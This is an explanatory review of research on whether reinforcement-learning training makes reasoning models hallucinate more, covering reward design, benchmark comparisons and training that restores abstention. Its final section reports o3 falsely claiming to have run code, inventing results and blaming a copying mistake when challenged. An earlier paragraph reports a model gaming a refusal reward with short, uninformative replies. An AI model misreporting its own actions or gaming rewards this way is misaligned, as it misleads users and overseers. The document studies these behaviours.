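As Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) explain in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, the standard reward for short questions is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. "I don't know" therefore earns the same zero as a mistake. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization, samples several responses to each problem and scores each one against the rest:

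advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model tries a problem eight times and produces one lucky right answer, five wrong answers and two abstentions. The right answer has an advantage of +2.65, while the wrong answers and abstentions each have −0.38. If none of the eight had been right, every advantage would have been zero, and training would not have made the wrong answers less likely.

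Over thousands of problems that all have an answer, a model that always answers will do at least as well as one that sometimes declines. Kalai and colleagues describe the same incentive in benchmarks, but here it acts directly on the model's weights. However, the model learns the habit of always answering on mathematics problems, and only experiments can show whether it carries over to questions about people.

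Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, give three more reasons why such rewards might cause hallucinations:

- Learning is unstable when right answers are rare. If the model is right with probability *p*, the variance of its updates relative to their squared average is (1 − p)/p, which is 99 when *p* is 1%.
- To find the rare right answers, the model has to keep its outputs varied, and varied outputs include more false ones.
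- A model that always gives the same wrong answer earns nothing and gets no signal to change.

The last point is also true of a model that always abstains, so it explains why wrong answers persist but not why they would become more common. The second point conflicts with several studies, reviewed by Hu and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning made outputs less varied, sometimes so much that training stalled. The equal treatment of errors and abstentions is the simpler explanation and is easier to test.

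### Accuracy before and after training

*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts on SimpleQA and on 17,944 questions from TriviaQA, an easier test. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Training | Models compared | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
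| | Qwen3-32B, reasoning off → on | 5.8 → 6.7 | 61.1 → 65.1 |
| | GLM-4-9B → GLM-4-Z1-9B | 3.5 → 4.5 | 48.2 → 50.6 |
| | GLM-4-32B-Base → GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4 → 9.0 | 68.1 → 70.8 |
| Reinforcement learning only | MiMo-7B-Base → MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B → DeepMath-Zero | 5.3 → 5.9 | 54.5 → 34.4 |
| | Qwen2.5-32B → DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
| Distillation only | Qwen2.5-14B → R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 5.1 → 5.2 | 64.3 → 58.6 |
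| | Qwen2.5-32B → R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 7.4 | 64.1 → 63.0 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B → R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
| | Llama-3.3-70B → R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |
| | Qwen3-14B-Base → Qwen3-14B | 7.8 → 5.2 | 60.6 → 62.3 |

Yao and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning tends to reduce hallucination, while either step alone increases it. Their grader had a separate label for questions the model did not attempt, but they report only accuracy, so anything other than a correct answer counts as hallucination, including "I don't know" and output that never reaches an answer.

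By that measure, o3 hallucinates less than o1, because its accuracy was higher on both PersonQA and SimpleQA. But o3 also gave more wrong answers on both. R1's 4.7-point gain on SimpleQA could have come with more, fewer or the same number of errors, depending on how often each model abstained. Losses in accuracy are also ambiguous, since MiMo's could have fallen because it declined to answer more often.

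Accuracy does show whether the models still produced the facts when asked. In the first group they did, which counts against the idea that reasoning training necessarily damages recall. But only one of those four pairs, GLM-4-32B, compares a model with its own starting point. Its 0.6-point gain on SimpleQA is about one standard error, though its 2.7-point gain on TriviaQA is well beyond chance. The researchers compared R1 with the finished V3 because DeepSeek-V3-Base was too expensive to run. Qwen3-32B is a single set of weights with reasoning switched off and on, so that pair tests the effect of thinking, not of training. GLM-4-9B stands in for a base model that its developer never released.

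The groups also differ in developer, training data and purpose, so the order of training steps is not the only possible cause of the pattern. Size alone probably doesn't explain it, because GLM-4-Z1-9B improved while the similar-sized MiMo got much worse. Hu and colleagues review studies of other skills that lend some support to the researchers' interpretation. In those studies, fine-tuning hurt performance on unfamiliar tasks, and later reinforcement learning partly restored it.

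Some of the losses in the other two groups come from broken output. DeepMath-Zero sometimes repeated one sentence until it reached its output limit. Asked what a character in *House of the Dragon* says about living in fear, it kept repeating the same invented line and never answered. Such repetition appeared in 14.7% of its failures on TriviaQA, and in another 4.3% the final answer didn't match the reasoning. Together, these failures affected about 12 of every 100 questions. Even if Qwen2.5-7B had answered all of those questions correctly, they could explain only about 12 of the 20 points that DeepMath-Zero lost.

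Wholesale forgetting is unlikely to have caused the rest. On average, DeepMath-Zero's weights changed about 290 times less than those of GLM-4-Z1-32B, which improved. A tiny change can still alter what a model retrieves, but it probably could not erase a fifth of the answers.

Yao and colleagues also measured how well the models' confidence matched their accuracy. They asked each TriviaQA question ten times and used the share of answers that agreed as the model's confidence. The average mismatch fell from 0.146 to 0.120 for GLM-4-Z1-32B, but rose by 0.042 for DeepMath-Zero and by 0.073 for Qwen3-14B. A larger mismatch makes a model less able to decide which questions to decline.

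The researchers also claim that the weaker models have partly lost the internal signal of their own uncertainty. This claim rests on a probe, a small classifier that tries to predict from a model's internal activity whether its answer will be right. But nine of the ten probe scores match the same models' TriviaQA accuracies to the decimal, which is exactly the result a probe that always predicted "right" would produce. MiMo's score was 15.5% on a two-way choice, where random guessing would get 50%. We therefore can't tell from the table whether the signal was lost.

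### The same models on tests of truthfulness

Li and Ng reached the opposite conclusion about the pair that gave Yao and colleagues their largest SimpleQA gain. They used three other tests:

- TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. A fine-tuned version of GPT-3 judges whether each answer is truthful.
- HalluQA is a Chinese test of 450 questions, with GPT-4 as the judge.
- HaluEval-QA has 10,000 questions, each with two candidate answers, and the model has to pick the correct one.

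The table shows percentages of truthful answers or correct choices, so higher is better.

| Models compared | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-QA | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 53.0 → 45.2 | 70.6 → 51.8 | 59.1 → 51.1 |
| GPT-4o → o1 | 59.0 → 62.4 | 62.6 → 70.2 | 53.1 → 56.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct → R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 36.7 → 6.9 | 38.4 → 11.6 | 32.0 → 3.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct → R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 26.4 → 8.8 | 36.7 → 14.6 | 12.2 → 4.6 |

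R1 did worse than V3 on all three tests, by more than chance would explain. The researchers conclude that this kind of training produces "dramatically higher" hallucination. But their chart of before-and-after pairs leaves out GPT-4o and o1, and o1 did better than GPT-4o on every test. Only its gain on HaluEval-QA is larger than chance would explain, but there is no sign in the results that reasoning training made OpenAI's model less truthful.

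R1 may have scored lower than V3 on TruthfulQA partly because it is more willing to answer, since a noncommittal reply counts as truthful on that benchmark. Willingness to answer cannot explain why R1's error rate on HaluEval-QA was 48%, against 29% for V3, because both models have to choose an answer there.

Those errors may not be hallucinations. A model that picks the wrong candidate has chosen a falsehood supplied by the test rather than inventing one. That is a failure of judgment, which may or may not go with a tendency to invent answers. The test is therefore better evidence that R1 got worse in some way than that it hallucinates more.

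The output format may also have lowered the scores. Random guessing would score 50% on HaluEval-QA, yet R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 11.6%. Either it usually chose the false candidate, or most of its responses were unusable. If it chose at random whenever it gave a usable answer, only 23% of its responses were usable. The prompt required the reasoning and the final answer in separate marked sections, with nothing but the answer in the second. Even the ordinary Qwen and Llama models scored below 40%, so the format may have affected every score in the table.

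Li and Ng inspected 200 questions that V3 had answered correctly and R1 had not. Most of R1's errors came from a mistake in its reasoning. The next most common error was a final answer that contradicted correct reasoning, and some responses were incomplete. Formatting therefore probably does not explain most of R1's own decline, although they did not examine the questions that R1 got right and V3 got wrong.

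These two studies report the main conflicting findings on fully trained reasoning models, a disagreement that a January 2026 survey by Hu and colleagues, which Yao also co-wrote, left open. Both can be right about R1, which may recall more facts than V3 but judge falsehoods less well. Neither study measured how often R1 gives a wrong answer where V3 would have abstained, the most important measurement for a comparison with o1 and o3.

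### Refusals on unanswerable problems

Unanswerable questions test this more cleanly. Any definite reply is an error, and knowing more facts doesn't help, so only the model's inclination to answer can affect the score.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four small models themselves, which removes most of the confounds in comparisons of released models. The training used about 40,000 competition mathematics problems and the usual reward for right answers. Before and after training, they tested the models on problems that lacked essential information, such as a word problem with a quantity deleted, and on factual questions that nobody can answer, such as where all aliens are located. Every prompt included an instruction for the model to reply "I don't know" if it did not know the answer.

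Refusals fell for all four models on all three tests. On one set of 600 word problems altered to be impossible, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% before training and 8% after, so the share it answered rose from 70% to 92%. The increase is real, but the model was already poor at refusing. Averaged over the tests, none of the four models refused more than about a fifth of the questions before training.

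The researchers counted a refusal only if the model wrote the exact refusal phrase in the box reserved for final answers. They counted a model as hallucinating if it explained why a problem was unsolvable but then put a conditional answer in the box. Since training rewards models for putting a number in the box, part of the drop in refusals could be a change in format.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) counts a much wider range of responses as abstentions, including caveats, requests for clarification and partial answers. It combines 20 datasets, which together contain more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright. One example is how much prednisone to give a dog, when the question includes the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. Other questions have false premises, depend on personal opinion or concern events after the model's training.

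The reasoning models s1 (built on Qwen2.5-32B) and R1-Distill-Llama-70B abstained 24% less on average than their ordinary counterparts. They often made up the missing details, and sometimes gave a definite answer after their reasoning had included doubts. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models internally represent a problem as unsolvable but don't state this in their output.

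This result supports the reward explanation less than it first appears to. Both models learned to reason by imitating written chains of thought, not through reinforcement learning, so a reward could have affected them only through the models that wrote those chains. Kirichenko and colleagues also capped most responses at 4,000 tokens, which a long chain of thought might use up before reaching a refusal. Their judge, a small Llama model, agreed with human labels 88% of the time, but this was measured on responses from GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B, neither of which is a reasoning model.

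Their better evidence comes from Tülu 3, a model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Abstention improved overall compared with the base model, though not on questions that lacked context. The last stage, reinforcement learning with verified answers, lowered abstention. Because each stage starts from the weights of the one before, this comparison isolates the effect of that stage better than comparing any two finished models could. The result is in the same direction as that of the experiment by Shi and colleagues, even though the two define abstention very differently.

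These two experiments are fairly close to the controlled comparison that Yu and colleagues looked for and could not find, but they measure refusals on unanswerable questions, whereas PersonQA's questions have answers. A model might become worse at spotting a trick problem without becoming more likely to guess someone's birthplace.

### Training that restores abstention

If the reward is the cause, changing it should reverse the effect. Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of their training problems with unanswerable versions and gave a point for refusing to answer them. The table shows the percentage of refusals after ordinary training and after the modified training.

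| Model | Word problems | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 → 81 | 1 → 94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 → 85 | 9 → 99 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 → 79 | 1 → 70 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 → 4 | 16 → 35 |

Some arithmetic suggests why so few examples had such a large effect. Let *q* be the chance that a problem is unanswerable and *p* the model's chance of solving it if it isn't. Answering earns (1 − q)p on average and refusing earns *q*, so refusing pays whenever

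p < q/(1 − q)

In ordinary training *q* is zero, so refusing never increases reward. If 10% of problems are unanswerable, even a model that can't distinguish them from solvable ones would gain by refusing any problem it had less than an 11% chance of solving. At 50%, it would gain by refusing everything. Shi and colleagues' results roughly fit this pattern. Making 1% of the problems unanswerable had little effect, while making 50% unanswerable cut Llama's average accuracy on solvable mathematics from 36% to 25%.

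At 10%, scores usually fell by no more than 5 points, though they fell further on one set of 40 problems. But all the solvable problems in these tests were mathematical. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 99% of the unanswerable factual questions, but nobody checked whether it still answered factual questions that have answers. It may have learned to recognize the limits of its knowledge, as the researchers believe, or just to refuse anything that doesn't look like mathematics.

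*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* fills that gap by further training Qwen3-8B, already a reasoning model, with a binary retrieval-augmented reward. A second model compares each response with web pages retrieved for the question. The response scores 1 if it contradicts nothing in those pages and 0 otherwise, so "I don't know" scores the same as a right answer. In the earlier example of eight attempts, this reward would change the advantage of each of the two abstentions from −0.38 to +1.29, and that of each of the five wrong answers from −0.38 to −0.77.

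A model that refused everything would get the maximum score under this rule. To prevent that, the training objective also penalizes the model for drifting from its original behavior, and the researchers stopped training if the score on any test of general ability fell by more than 10%. When they made the drift penalty too weak, the model exploited the rule by giving very short, uninformative replies.

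They tested the result on PopQA, which asks short factual questions, and GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Models could abstain in one version of each test and had to give their best guess in the other. The figures are percentages of all questions. The shares of right answers with abstention allowed are derived from the published rates.

| Test | Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right when made to guess |
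|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Before | 20 | 71 | 8 | 20.2 |
| PopQA | After | 18 | 27 | 55 | 20.6 |
| GPQA | Before | 49 | 50 | 1 | 48.2 |
| GPQA | After | 44 | 28 | 28 | 48.8 |

On PopQA, the model gave 47 fewer answers per hundred questions, and only about 2 of those would have been right. Accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. On GPQA, about 17% of the answers it withheld would have been right, which is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. On average, then, the model declined questions it was more likely to get wrong.

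The last column matters most for o1 and o3. When Qwen3-8B had to guess, it did as well after training as before, so its knowledge was essentially unchanged, while its overall error rate on PopQA fell by 44 points. The smaller Qwen3-4B's error rate fell by 36 points, and its accuracy when made to guess stayed at 16.4%. If a developer had released the cautious version of Qwen3-8B first and the original second, headlines could have reported that the model's hallucination rate had nearly tripled, even though its knowledge had not changed.

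Biographies changed in a similar way. The number of claims per biography fell from 30.0 with the original model to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so most of the reduction was in incorrect claims.

Reinforcement learning doesn't have to make models less truthful. Li and Ng trained Qwen2.5-7B with rewards for correct answers and for each sentence of reasoning that was true when checked against supplied evidence. This raised its TruthfulQA score from 38.2% to 58.4% and its score on grade-school mathematics from 65.2% to 89.5%. Chen, Asai and colleagues found that a reward for general quality had little effect on accuracy. The share of false claims in long answers rose from 61.9% to 65.4%, while the share of wrong short answers fell from 60.6% to 58.4%.

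None of these experiments used o1 or o3, and OpenAI has not published the rewards it used to train either. The models tested were also far smaller, with at most 8 billion parameters in the experiments that changed the reward. The experiments show that training can change the error rate by much more than the 17-point difference between o1 and o3 without changing what the model knows, but they don't show that OpenAI's training did this.

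### Invented actions

Some falsehoods are about what the model itself has done, and these don't depend on how many questions it answers. o3's claim to have used a MacBook Pro comes from an April 2025 Transluce study of a pre-release version of the model. In these conversations o3 had no tool for running code, but it told users that it had run programs, reported the results and defended the story when they questioned it. When a user asked for a large prime number, o3 gave a number that it said it had tested. The user pointed out that the number wasn't prime, and o3 blamed a copying mistake.

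A model's threshold for answering questions about the world doesn't explain false claims to have run code. A model with no code tool has not run any code, and "I can't run code here" is a correct and complete answer, not an abstention. The choice of score and the size of PersonQA don't explain these claims either. The claims are hallucinations by any definition in use, and of the more worrying kind, because a user is likely to trust a result more if the model says it ran a test.

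Rewarding right answers may also contribute. A checker that looks only at the final answer gives full marks to a correct solution that includes an invented test run, so training does nothing to discourage the invention. Transluce suggested this as one possible cause. Another is that the o-series models do not see their reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation. When a user asks how o3 got an earlier number, the model no longer has that reasoning and may invent a plausible account instead. That would be a fault in how OpenAI runs the model, and fixing it might not require retraining.

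Transluce found such claims more often in OpenAI's reasoning models than in its GPT models. This is evidence of a difference between the two families, but it provides little evidence about the rise from o1 to o3, since both are reasoning models. The two families also differ in many ways besides reasoning training. For example, OpenAI trained o3 to use tools, and a model trained this way may describe using tools when it has none.

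The study wasn't designed to measure how often this happens in ordinary use. The researchers and an automated questioner steered conversations toward tasks that call for code, then pressed the model about its answers. OpenAI may also have changed the model before release. A better measurement would be fairly easy to make, because a program can check a model's claims to have run code against a log of its tool calls. Researchers could count the false claims made by copies of one model saved before and after reinforcement learning to see whether the training itself produces them.
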